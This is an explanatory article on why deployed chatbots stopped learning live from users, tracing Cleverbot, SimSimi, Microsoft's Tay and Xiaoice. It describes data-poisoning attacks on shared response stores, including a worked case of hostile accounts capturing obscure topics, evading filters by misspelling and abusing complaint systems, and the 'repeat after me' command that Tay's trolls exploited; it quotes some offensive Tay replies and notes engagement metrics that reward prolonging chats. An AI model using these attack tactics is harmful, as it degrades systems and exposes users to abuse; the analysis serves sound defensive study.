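# Why deployed chatbots stopped learning live from their users after Tay

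## What does it mean for a chatbot to learn online from its users?

A chatbot learns online when its operator lets live conversations update it continuously, so what one person types can soon change what other people receive. Most of today's assistants do not learn this way. The usual explanation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day after it posted racist messages. To judge that explanation, we need to know what a chatbot can learn from its users, where it stores what it learns, and how easily a hostile group can influence it.

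"Online" here refers to when the model is updated, not to the internet. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) contrasts it with batch learning, in which developers collect the training data first and then train the model, usually offline because training takes so many resources. Adding new data often means retraining from scratch. An online learner receives data one item at a time and updates at every step. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) separates fully online algorithms, which update on each item, from semi-online ones, which update after a small batch and suit deep neural networks better because training is more stable.

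How often a public chatbot updates matters less than what happens between updates. A bot that trains every hour on the last hour's chats, without anyone reviewing them, has much the same weakness as one that updates after every message. Offline training leaves time for people to select the data and test the result before releasing it to users.

Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn offline. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and then the developer freezes them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes pretraining as a process that ends before use, so the base model learns nothing further while people talk to it. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the provider updates a deployed model centrally, in cycles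 of weeks to months rather than after each conversation.

### Where the lesson is kept

Suppose a user tells a chatbot something false about a local politician. The falsehood could end up in the weights, in a store of replies that all users share, or in material that the system keeps for that one user. (Lin divides things a little differently, into weights, context and external storage. But external storage can be private or shared, and for everybody else that is the difference that counts.)

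What a chatbot learns in its weights normally affects everyone, because all users talk to the same network. The change takes effect when the operator puts the new weights into service, which could be minutes later for a system that trains on live chat and months later for one that waits for the next release. Removing what was learned is hard because the network does not store it as a separate record that can be deleted. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells people who ask about their personal data that its models do not store text like a database, which limits its ability to pick out one person's information. The exact remedy is to retrain the model on everything except the offending data. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible in most cases, and *TRACE* (2026) calls it impractical for large language models, so most research goes into approximate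 methods that adjust the weights to weaken the unwanted influence. An operator can also return to an older saved copy, but this loses everything the model has learned since. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that when someone turns off training on their Claude chats, the chats they had already allowed stay in the training runs under way.

Some of a model's weights can be specific to one user. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a research system that writes each user's facts into a few rows of a memory table inside the model and swaps those rows in when that user sends a request. All users share the part of the model used to reason about those facts. In the big public assistants, though, a change to the weights still affects every user.

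A shared response store is a database of past messages and replies from which a chatbot picks its answers. A new entry can reach any user whose message matches it, as soon as the next message. A bad entry is much easier to remove than memory in the model's weights, though somebody still has to find it among millions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes stored text as visible, editable units, in contrast to memory in the weights.

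Shared stores have recently returned, now attached to frozen models. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe one that their own firm, The Memory Company, develops. After each task, an AI agent writes a short rule in plain language, which every agent connected to the store can then look up, whichever user it is serving. A safety filter screens the rules, and no human curates them. So a system can learn online from its users without changing its weights, and one user may be able to affect another even when the model is frozen.

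The mildest form of online learning affects only one user. Each time the model answers, it receives text called its context, which includes the conversation so far. Anything the user has said there can shape the next reply until it drops out of the context. Many assistants also keep a memory, which is a set of notes about the user that the system adds to the context of later conversations. These notes can also take effect immediately, and only for that user.

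Users can correct or delete a saved memory fairly easily. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how, but deleting the chat in which a user mentioned something does not necessarily delete the memory saved from it. The user has to delete both, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. On personal accounts, a different setting controls whether OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models. If that setting is on, one person's private note can later enter the weights through offline training.

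### What users say and how they react

Chatbots also differ in what they take from their users. A chatbot can imitate users by drawing on their words for its own replies, or it can use their reactions to replies it has already given, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion, or a longer conversation. Reactions used for training are called feedback signals.

Both kinds of learning also happen offline, through procedures that change the model's weights. Lin describes how developers tune a model to imitate curated pairs of instructions and answers, and also tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply a reward.

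Imitation teaches a chatbot more per message than ratings do, but it is also riskier, because a user can supply a sentence that the chatbot would never have produced on its own. A thumbs-up can only strengthen a reply it has already produced. Tablan and colleagues measured something close to this difference, using 97 simulated bank customer service tasks with four attempts at each. When agents running on Mistral Large learned only whether they had succeeded, their success rate rose to 1.6 times that of agents without the memory. When they also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it rose to 2.6 times. The feedback was always truthful, so the experiment did not test dishonest users, but a user who teaches false answers would presumably have more influence than one who gives false ratings.

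Feedback signals can teach a chatbot the wrong thing even when no user acts in bad faith. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) proposes judging social chatbots, including Microsoft's Chinese bot Xiaoice, by the number of conversation turns per session. That is a reasonable measure of whether people enjoy talking to a bot, but a system trained directly on it would learn to keep people talking, whether or not it did them any good.

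### Jabberwacky, Cleverbot and SimSimi

Early chatbots could not learn from their users. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966, ran on scripts written by hand. Its successors Parry and Alice also relied on rules, according to Shum and colleagues.

Rollo Carpenter took another approach with Cleverbot, which reuses what people have typed to it. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind the bot, dates Carpenter's idea to 1982 and the program's first appearance on the internet, as Jabberwacky, to 1996, though De Angeli and Carpenter's *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities* gives 1997. It became Cleverbot in 2006. Existor illustrates the mechanism with an empty database. The first user types "hello", and the program stores the word and repeats it because it has nothing else stored. The user then types "how are you?", and the program records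 this as a suitable reply to "hello". From then on it compares each conversation with all the earlier ones it can search and replies with a line that someone once typed at a similar point. By January 2016, two months before Tay, Cleverbot was collecting between 4 and 7 million exchanges a day and choosing its replies from 279 million.

De Angeli and Carpenter call the result "essentially a mirror of its audience". Jabberwacky often claimed to be human because most of its users had claimed the same, and it often accused them of being robots. In a day of logs from November 2004, De Angeli and Carpenter found that insulting and offensive terms made up about a tenth of the common word stems users had typed, and that 14 conversations were mainly about hard-core sex. But Jabberwacky stayed fairly polite because its operators filtered most of this out. Existor describes similar filters for Cleverbot,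 which are largely hand-made lists of forbidden strings.

SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002, openly asks users to teach it an answer when it has none, and adds that answer to its main database, which now holds more than 115 million pairs, according to *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025). In their App Store description, SimSimi's makers say that tens of millions of people taught it every word by hand. Microsoft's developers write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that they used SimSimi as a benchmark for the first Xiaoice, which also drew on a store of replies, and that SimSimi inspired how they designed and deployed their bot.

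SimSimi's users taught it a lot of abusive language, but it stayed in service. A journalist who tried it for The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) found most of its replies extremely rude or even racist, and compared it to Tay.

### How a few accounts can take over a topic

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot answers questions on a topic by picking a reply at random from a shared store. The store holds 20 honest replies on the topic. Then 40 hostile accounts send 200 messages about it in an hour, and the bot stores every one. This is data poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in a system's training data or response store to change its behaviour. The operator has two possible checks, a limit of one entry per account and a filter that catches 95% of hostile messages and is optimistically assumed never to remove an honest one.

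| Check | Hostile replies stored | Honest replies | Chance of a hostile reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 200/220 = 91% |
| One entry per account | 40 | 20 | 40/60 = 67% |
| Filter | 10 | 20 | 10/30 = 33% |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 2/22 = 9% |

The limit cuts the number of hostile entries to a fifth, and the filter cuts it to a twentieth of that, leaving one in a hundred. About one user in eleven still gets a hostile reply, because there are so few honest entries to outnumber the hostile ones.

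With *h* hostile replies and *n* honest ones, the chance of drawing a hostile one is *h*/(*h* + *n*). The attackers control *h*, but *n* depends on how much everyone else has talked about the topic, so little-discussed topics are the easiest to capture. If the topic had 2,000 honest replies, the same 200 hostile messages would give a 9% chance (200/2,200) with no checks, which is the same as the chance for the small topic with both checks. If it had only one honest reply, the two messages that get past both checks would make up 67% of the store, and if it had none, they would make up 100%.

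SimSimi's users found the topics it had been taught least about, the names of private individuals. Nobody had taught it anything kind about an ordinary schoolchild because nobody had any reason to. TheJournal.ie (2017) reported warnings from Irish parents and teachers that children were using the app for bullying, and explained how a small group could attach abuse to a person's name without that person being able to stop it. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety organisation, described young people typing in their own names and finding anonymous remarks about themselves.

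A chatbot can also have few stored lines in a less common language. Existor counted about 40,000 Greek rows in Cleverbot's active database, and its lists of forbidden strings were more complete for English than for most other languages. An attacker writing in Greek would have had fewer honest lines to outnumber and probably a weaker filter to get past, though Existor mentions no such attack.

The table's figures also hold only if attackers do not adapt. Song, Hong and colleagues studied 6.25 million SimSimi exchanges in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (2024) and warned that users can get past many current filters by deliberately misspelling words. If misspelling cut the share of hostile replies caught by the invented filter from 95% to 50%, 20 would survive both checks and the topic would be half captured. Ten times as many accounts would have the same effect even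 if the filter still caught 95%. A filter that looks for offensive words also misses politely worded lies.

Random drawing is a simplification too. The Next Web describes SimSimi as working that way, but *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which was written with access to SimSimi's data, describes a search for the stored reply most similar and appropriate to the user's message. With that kind of matching, the choice depends less on how many entries of each kind are stored and more on how they are worded. One hostile entry that closely matches a common question could be chosen every time someone asks it.

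An operator might rely on users to help remove the bad replies a chatbot has learned. Chkroun and Azaria (2018), in *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, tried this with Safebot, a chatbot that people teach in ordinary language. One volunteer taught it 15 replies. A second, posing as a malicious user, added 52, most of them offensive. A third scolded the bot whenever it was rude, and each time Safebot deleted the reply and kept it as an example of what to refuse. A fourth then tried to teach it two offensive replies, and it refused one. Four people are too few to measure how well the method works, but the demonstration does show users' reactions repairing some of the damage done by imitation.

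Chkroun and Azaria also recognized that hostile users could abuse the method by telling the bot that its good replies are offensive. To guard against this, they treat a user as malicious only after three of that user's replies have drawn complaints. This protects honest teachers from a bad reputation, but the bot could still lose the replies they taught. In the invented case, the 40 accounts could complain about the 20 honest replies. If the bot deleted those on request, only the two hostile replies that got past both checks would remain.

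## What happened to Tay, and how much of it was learning?

The surviving evidence only weakly supports the usual story that users taught Tay to be racist, much as SimSimi's users had taught that chatbot to swear. Tay produced many of the worst tweets, perhaps nearly all, by repeating sentences when users told it to, which takes no learning. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown whether the rest came from that day's conversations or from the text Microsoft had used to build the bot.

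### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. They designed it to chat playfully with Americans aged 18 to 24, and Microsoft hoped it would repeat the success of its Xiaoice chatbot in China. According to Tay's website, quoted in Hypebeast's *Get a Virtual Best Friend With Microsoft's @TayAndYou*, the bot's main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Improvisational comedians supplied some of its banter.

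Microsoft promised that Tay would improve with conversation. Kati London, who led Tay's development, told BuzzFeed News for a launch-day article that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets". When asked how, she said only that it was "part of the special sauce". On Tay's website, Microsoft made the narrower promise that chatting would make Tay smarter "so the experience can be more personalized for you" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). The privacy notice, reproduced by Windows Central, said that Tay might build a simple profile of each user to personalise its replies, and that Microsoft might keep users' anonymised conversations for up to a year to help improve the service.

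A profile of that kind is a memory that affects one user. Keeping conversations for a year to improve the service is compatible with ordinary offline training. So Microsoft could have kept all these promises without online learning. It may have built online learning too, but none of these launch statements describes it.

TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) puts Tay's first tweet at 1:14 pm, which is 12:14 GMT if the Lagos-based site used local time. According to The Drum, Tay left Twitter at 4:20 am GMT the next morning with a message about needing sleep. That is just over 16 hours, in which Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, so staff could not have read them all before they went out.

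Tay's tweets included support for Nazis and insults aimed at women and Black people, as AFP reported in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). One called for genocide. Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets. On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized publicly, writing that the company was "deeply sorry" and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

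Tay came back online on 30 March, which Microsoft said happened inadvertently during testing. Fortune (2016) describes it talking to itself and several other accounts, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the rate of the first day. The loop looks like an ordinary software fault.

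### A "coordinated attack" on what?

Microsoft's explanation shifted over two days. On 24 March the company called Tay a machine learning project and added, in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement that day, made to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". By 25 March it was describing "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee called the vulnerability a critical oversight but, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out, did not say what Microsoft had overlooked.

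Calling it a coordinated attack explains who did it but not how. The attackers would have exploited a vulnerability whether they filled a shared response store with abuse or found a command that made the bot say anything they liked. Lee's apology could support either explanation. Lee promised to limit "technical exploits", which sounds like a bug, but also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which sounds like learning, although that remark was about AI systems in general.

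Much of the press concluded that Tay had learned from its users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* said that Tay had absorbed users' invective until it began to "regurgitate" it unaided. In a Wired report preserved by the AI Incident Database, the founder of another chatbot company guessed that Tay kept adding users' exact conversations to its corpus. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, similarly said in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded users' text, sliced it up and reassembled it. He thought "learning" too grand a word for that. But Cleverbot does much the same, and if Tay also reused one person's words in replies to another, it was learning online in the sense that matters here.

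To show that Tay absorbed abuse, someone would need to find a message in which a user sends Tay an offensive line and a later one in which Tay uses it, unprompted, with someone else. BuzzFeed News does not provide such a pair. Its main example instead shows Tay repeating a remark on command. A user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then typed "repeat after me" and got the remark.

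### The command

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), from tweets and threads on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00. Its users provoked the bot more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me", and at 16:55 somebody posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

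Thomas does not give a time zone for these events. The updates to the post use Pacific time, but Virginia is on Eastern time, and the choice between them changes how far into Tay's brief run each event happened.

| Event | Time since first tweet, if Eastern | Time since first tweet, if Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| First /pol/ thread (11:00) | 2 h 46 min | 5 h 46 min |
| Command found (about 16:50) | 8 h 36 min | 11 h 36 min |
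| Instructions posted (16:55) | 8 h 41 min | 11 h 41 min |
| Tay leaves Twitter | 16 h 6 min | 16 h 6 min |

Either way, /pol/ users spent nearly six hours provoking Tay before they had the instructions, and Thomas judged that they had not poisoned it in that time. This is the closest the day came to a test of the learning explanation, and the result was evidence against it. But that result is one person's reading of some forum threads, without a count of tweets from before and after.

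At first Thomas believed that the command itself poisoned Tay. On this account, Tay added each dictated sentence to its language system and could use the words in later replies, so the trolls were teaching it. Later the same day Thomas added a correction: "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong." A search had found no evidence that Tay used the dictated text again. Tay seemed to repeat a sentence once, on request, and the trolls then retweeted it or shared a screenshot.

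Thomas's unsuccessful search makes it unlikely that Tay frequently reused dictated lines, but it cannot rule out occasional reuse. If Tay had stored those lines for everyone, as Cleverbot stores what people type, they should have started turning up in its replies to other people. At about 6,000 tweets an hour, there were many chances for this to happen, and many people were watching for it. But Thomas searched after Microsoft had deleted many of the worst tweets, and had no access to Tay's code or records.

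Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger whose tweets had alerted Thomas to the command, went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). Ottenheimer reports analysing tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and finding that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictation. Counts supporting this would nearly settle the matter, but the post gives none, and Ottenheimer describes the sample of tweets it includes as small and non-random. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), despite its headline, reached a milder version of the same view after a search through Tay's tweets, finding that many of the nastiest were repeated at users' command but some of the weirder ones were not.

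Screenshots make it hard to judge what share of Tay's tweets users dictated. Ottenheimer explains that a troll would tell Tay to repeat something and then capture only the last tweet, so the bot seemed to have come up with it on its own. After Microsoft deleted the original tweets, those cropped images became a large part of the surviving record.

The command matters to the usual lesson about Tay because it didn't depend on the bot learning. If Microsoft had turned off Tay's learning before the launch but left the command in, users could have dictated the same sentences just as quickly, and newspapers would have printed the same screenshots.

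Nobody has established why the command was there. Thomas guessed that developers had added it for their own use and forgotten to remove it, and blamed poor quality control. A follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), attributed the command to ALICE, a rule-based chatbot whose rules anyone can copy. Some versions of ALICE contain rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". But when Thomas typed "repeat after me" into a public copy of ALICE, it answered with three dots. Only "repeat this" made it echo the text. Ottenheimer called the post "scientific proof", but it shows only that older bots had such commands, not that Tay used ALICE's rules.

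Alternatively, Microsoft may have included the command on purpose. BuzzFeed News describes it as a call-and-response game, and Tay had other games, including Two Truths and a Lie. If the command was intentional, the oversight was letting Tay play the game from a public account with no limit on what people could dictate.

### Replies that nobody dictated

Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay "was toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". He pointed to a reply that copied a tweet from a month earlier word for word, and observed that many of Tay's most noticed replies were near-exact repeats of old text. On this view, Tay might not have learned online at all.

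The duplicate is good evidence that Tay reused text from before its release. It is weaker evidence that the text was toxic, because the reply Merity chose to show was witty. Microsoft's assurance that it had cleaned and filtered the data is also weak evidence that the text was not toxic. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but a filter for vulgar words would let through a politely worded sentence praising Hitler.

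Tay could also post offensive things that came from neither its training text nor what users had taught it. It had a feature that circled a face in a photo and posted a caption over it, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. Merity notes that the feature had only a small number of captions, so anyone could keep trying until a complimentary one appeared on Hitler's face.

In several of the remaining replies, Tay seems to have combined words without any grasp of their meaning. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes this as word association by a system that had no opinion about history, which seems right. The same four words could have answered a question about the plot of a film. Tay could have picked them up from a user that afternoon or from a tweet written years before.

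The Verge also found that Tay contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer and also wrote "i love feminism now". When sent the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, it praised Jenner as a hero in one reply and denied that she was a real woman in another. No user had dictated either reply. If hostile users had been steadily retraining the bot, its replies on a topic should have got worse as the day went on. A bot drawing on a large collection of other people's opinions would produce both friendly and hostile replies at any hour. The Verge does not give the order of the replies on either topic, so they do not decide between the two explanations, but they fit the second at least as well.

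On one topic, Tay's answers do seem to have changed during the day, but away from what users wanted. Users had pressed Tay to endorse Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and one early reply seemed to go along with it. Later, Tay answered questions about Gamergate with one of a couple of nearly identical lines that condemned it and declared all genders equal. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's editorial staff had stepped in. Thomas thought a rule was bypassing the language system. If the Post has the order right, Microsoft made the clearest change in Tay's behaviour that day.

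### The Ricky Gervais reply

The best-known offensive reply that Tay produced without the command was about the British comedian Ricky Gervais. A user called Brennan asked it "is Ricky Gervais an atheist?", according to HuffPost's *Ricky Gervais Just Got Compared To Hitler By Microsoft's Chatbot*. The conversation had been banal until Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

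The reply is better evidence than most of the screenshots because Thomas recovered it from Google's cached copy of the Twitter thread, which showed the preceding message. Thomas had begun searching after Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* reported that only some of the offensive tweets were repetitions. The reply shows that the command cannot account for all of them, since Tay insulted a living person and mentioned Hitler in answer to an innocent question.

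It cannot show where the sentence came from. Thomas thought the sentence was typical of a system that builds sentences from a large body of text. Such a system links Gervais to atheism and atheism to Hitler, then fits the names into a template. Thomas imagined the same template producing a harmless answer, that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. The links between Gervais, atheism and Hitler could have come from public data collected before the launch, since people had long argued about Hitler and atheism online, or from users, who had been talking to Tay about Hitler for much of the day. Tay could also have had a whole sentence of this kind stored and changed only the name.

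Choosing between these would require finding the line, or parts of it, in text from before 23 March or in a message a user sent Tay earlier that day. Merity found a different reply in older text, but none of these accounts identifies either kind of source for the Gervais reply. Ottenheimer dismisses it as one of a couple of illogical sequences out of nearly 100,000 tweets. That is a fair point about how rare the published examples are, but it doesn't explain how Tay produced a reply that no one dictated.

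### Why MITRE calls it data poisoning

Security specialists have mostly adopted the version in which Tay learned from its users. The American non-profit MITRE lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" in MITRE ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and names 4chan users as the attackers. In a July 2026 memo, the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) put Tay first among its prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

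According to MITRE, the attackers reached Tay through Twitter, where it used its conversations as training data. This gave them a feedback loop to exploit. They used "repeat after me" to skew the data towards racist language, which Tay internalised and repeated, unprompted, to "innocent users". MITRE classifies this skewing under a technique that MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* defines as modifying the data or labels that an AI model uses.

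The public evidence supports the first step and the use of the command. The remaining steps depend on dictated text entering Tay's data and reappearing in conversations with other people. Thomas claimed that this happened, then checked the claim and withdrew it within a day. MITRE's entry does not identify a tweet in which it happened. Without this, Tay was only following an instruction, which does not change its data and so is not data poisoning.

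MITRE may know more than it has published. Its Tay entry lists "Microsoft" as the reporter, and if Microsoft's engineers supplied the account from their own records, it deserves more weight than any blogger's reconstruction. The label could also mean only that Microsoft disclosed the incident. In the same file, MITRE lists PyTorch, a software project, as the reporter of an attack that PyTorch had announced itself. The Tay entry's four references are two incident databases, Lee's apology and a retrospective, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Only the apology comes from Microsoft, and it doesn't name the vulnerability.

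MITRE's entry also wrongly describes Tay's predecessors as using pre-programmed scripts. Cleverbot and SimSimi had already been reusing their users' words for years.

### What Microsoft's logs could settle

Thomas accepted that persistent trolling can corrupt a chatbot, and quoted an anonymous developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after going live. The bot had picked up the hatred of one particularly vitriolic user, who was identified from its logs. Only Microsoft could search Tay's logs in the same way.

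To settle the question, the logs would have to record what the user had just typed before each offensive tweet and whether the reply came from a fixed rule, a stored line or newly generated text. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog who claimed to have worked on Tay called it a search engine, but nobody has verified this. If a reply drew on stored text, a line from February 2016 would support Merity's account, while a line that a different user had typed that afternoon would support MITRE's.

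Comparing copies of Tay's weights, and of its response store if it had one, from the start and end of the day would show whether users had changed either. Comparing the replies users didn't dictate, from before and after they found the "repeat after me" command, would show whether dictated text had influenced them. Edit records would show who wrote the Gamergate answers.

Microsoft has published none of this, and some of it may no longer exist. Under the privacy notice, Microsoft could keep users' conversations for up to one year, a limit that passed in March 2017 for conversations from Tay's first day.

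## How did Xiaoice learn from its users' conversations?

Microsoft has published little about how Tay worked, but it has described its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice in some detail. Microsoft saved users' conversations with Xiaoice, filtered them, and searched them for replies to later users. By 2018, about 70% of Xiaoice's replies came from its own past conversations. Whether this was online learning depends on how soon Xiaoice could reuse a new conversation, which Microsoft's published accounts do not specify.

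### What happened to a message

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* describes the system as it stood in 2018. In one example, a user is chatting about the singer Ashin. Xiaoice mentions his song "The Time Machine", and the user types "Oh? Never heard of that". The system first rewrites this as "Oh? Never heard of The Time Machine", so that it can search for a reply without the earlier lines. It then labels the message with its topic and the user's mood and intention, and adds the user's age, gender, job and interests if it has a profile. It also labels the kind of reply to look for, which has to suit Xiaoice's persona, an 18-year-old girl.

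Some messages trigger a special skill, such as the weather report. For the rest, three components propose replies:

- A search engine retrieves up to 400 candidates from the paired database, a response store that pairs messages with replies. It searches by keyword and by meaning.
- A neural network trained on the same database writes up to 20 candidates, word by word.
- A second search covers the unpaired database, which holds single sentences from public lectures and news reports. These sentences were not replies to anything, so the system finds them through related topics. A question about Beijing can lead it to a sentence about the Great Wall. This search adds up to 400 more candidates.

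A ranking model scores all the candidate replies on how well they fit the message, the conversation and the persona. The system then picks one at random from those above a set score. This helps explain why people could ask Xiaoice the same question several times and get different answers, as Yongdong Wang, who led the Microsoft group responsible for the bot, noted in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016).

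The ranking model learned from replies labelled on a scale from 0 to 2. A 0 means the reply is irrelevant or unsympathetic and would probably end the conversation. A 1 means it is acceptable and would keep the conversation going, and a 2 means it would delight the user and drive the conversation forward. In one example, the message comes from someone with a stomach ache. Asking whether they have been drinking hot water scores 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. The scale does not separately rate whether a reply is true or useful.

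If no candidate is good enough, the search takes too long, or the user's message contains something improper, Xiaoice gives an editorial reply that staff wrote in advance, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* describes a reply from 2014 that may have been one of these. When asked to name China's recent leaders or its Nobel Peace Prize winner, the bot answered that it had no idea about all that.

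### How a conversation got back into the store

Xiaoice started with other people's conversations, which Global Voices reports were 15 million pieces of real online chat. According to The New York Times' *For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program* (2015), Microsoft searched the Chinese internet for human conversations and picked out pairs of questions and answers.

After the launch in May 2014, Microsoft also began to collect Xiaoice's conversations with its users. By May 2018 it had more than 30 billion conversation pairs, an average of about 20 million a day. That was three to five times as many as Cleverbot was collecting in early 2016.

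A message-and-reply pair had to pass several filters before Xiaoice could reuse it. The system labelled each pair much as it labelled new messages, and kept it only if the reply was empathetic and suited the persona. The developers also removed pairs with personal information, inappropriate content, garbled code or spelling mistakes. They then indexed the remaining pairs for the search engine. Microsoft collected 30 billion pairs, but the developers do not say how many passed the filters.

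Microsoft was also selective about which conversations Xiaoice learned from. Di Li, the manager in charge of Xiaoice, said in *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018) that early on the team discarded data from requests for facts and simple commands because it wanted conversations that would help build a personality.

Microsoft also trained the neural network on the stored pairs, so users' conversations could affect Xiaoice's weights as well as its shared response store. The pairs helped determine which topics the system treated as related, because it linked two topics only if they came up together often enough in stored conversations.

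In January 2016, two months before Tay's launch, Wang wrote that 26% of the data in Xiaoice's core chat software came from its own conversations with people, and that it had entered a "self-learning" loop. The 70% figure from 2018 is the share of replies that Xiaoice retrieved from its past conversations, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the practice grew. Wang's article shows that Microsoft was openly reusing conversations with Xiaoice's users when it released Tay.

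Microsoft had given a different account six months earlier. Yao Baogang, the manager of the Xiaoice program in Beijing, told The New York Times that the company stored users' questions only briefly and then deleted them. "We don't keep any of the data," he said. This contradicts both Wang's account and the developers', in which collection began after the 2014 launch. Perhaps Yao meant only records that could be traced to a particular person, but few readers would have understood him that way. The developers' account is more likely to be right, since it explains what Microsoft did with the conversations. The World of Chinese's *Love Bytes* (2021) also describes users' secrets and personal information as stored on Xiaoice's servers.

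### Whose words did Xiaoice reuse?

Xiaoice's developers say only that the bot and its users generated the pairs together. A pair could be a user's message and the bot's reply, or the bot's message and a user's reply, and the developers do not say whether the store held one kind or both. The 70% figure therefore does not establish that most of Xiaoice's replies were things users had once typed.

If Xiaoice stored what people typed in response to its lines, as Cleverbot did, a hostile user could have supplied a sentence for it to use, provided the sentence got past the filters. If it stored only its own replies, matched with the users' messages they answered, nobody could have added new words directly to the replies it could choose from. It would still have learned from users, because each conversation gave it another example of when to use a reply.

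Even then, users could have taught it something harmful. Suppose someone asks whether a certain ethnic group is inferior, and the bot answers "Yes". If the system stores that question and answer, it may give the same answer to the next person who asks. A filter that checks only the reply would miss this. In their discussion of ethics, the developers note that a simple "Yes" can be offensive in some contexts.

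Wang's remark that conversations had added to Xiaoice's "store of known conversational scenarios" fits either reading. So the 70% figure shows that Xiaoice relied heavily on past conversations, but not how often it repeated its users' own words.

### Why stored replies were worth keeping

Microsoft had a good reason to keep a large response store, because in 2018 stored replies were much better than the ones its neural network wrote. The developers compared a system that only retrieved replies from the paired database, one that only generated them, and a hybrid that did both. All three used the same ranking model. Three human judges scored each reply from 0 to 2.

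| System | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 35.0% | 42.9% | 22.1% | 0.87 |
| Neural network only | 66.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% | 1.09 |

Two-thirds of the neural network's replies scored 0. If Microsoft had removed the store and relied on this network with its weights frozen, Xiaoice would have become a much worse companion. The network was still useful alongside the store because it could supply a reply when the store had no good match, and the ranking model could filter out its weaker replies.

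The test does not show how much of the store's advantage came from Xiaoice's users, because the developers did not report separate scores for replies from users' conversations and replies from the wider internet. They also did not ask the judges to score safety, so the test cannot show which system was more likely to post something offensive.

### Learning from what kept people talking

Xiaoice's developers also learned from how users reacted. Their main measure was conversation turns per session, which Shum and colleagues had proposed. A turn is one exchange between the user and the bot. Shum and colleagues expected a web search to take one turn and a personal assistant up to three, but they wanted a social chatbot to reach at least ten.

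A chatbot can easily raise this number by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?" The developers therefore averaged it over millions of users and a period of one to six months, reasoning that bland questions might prolong a conversation but would eventually drive people away.

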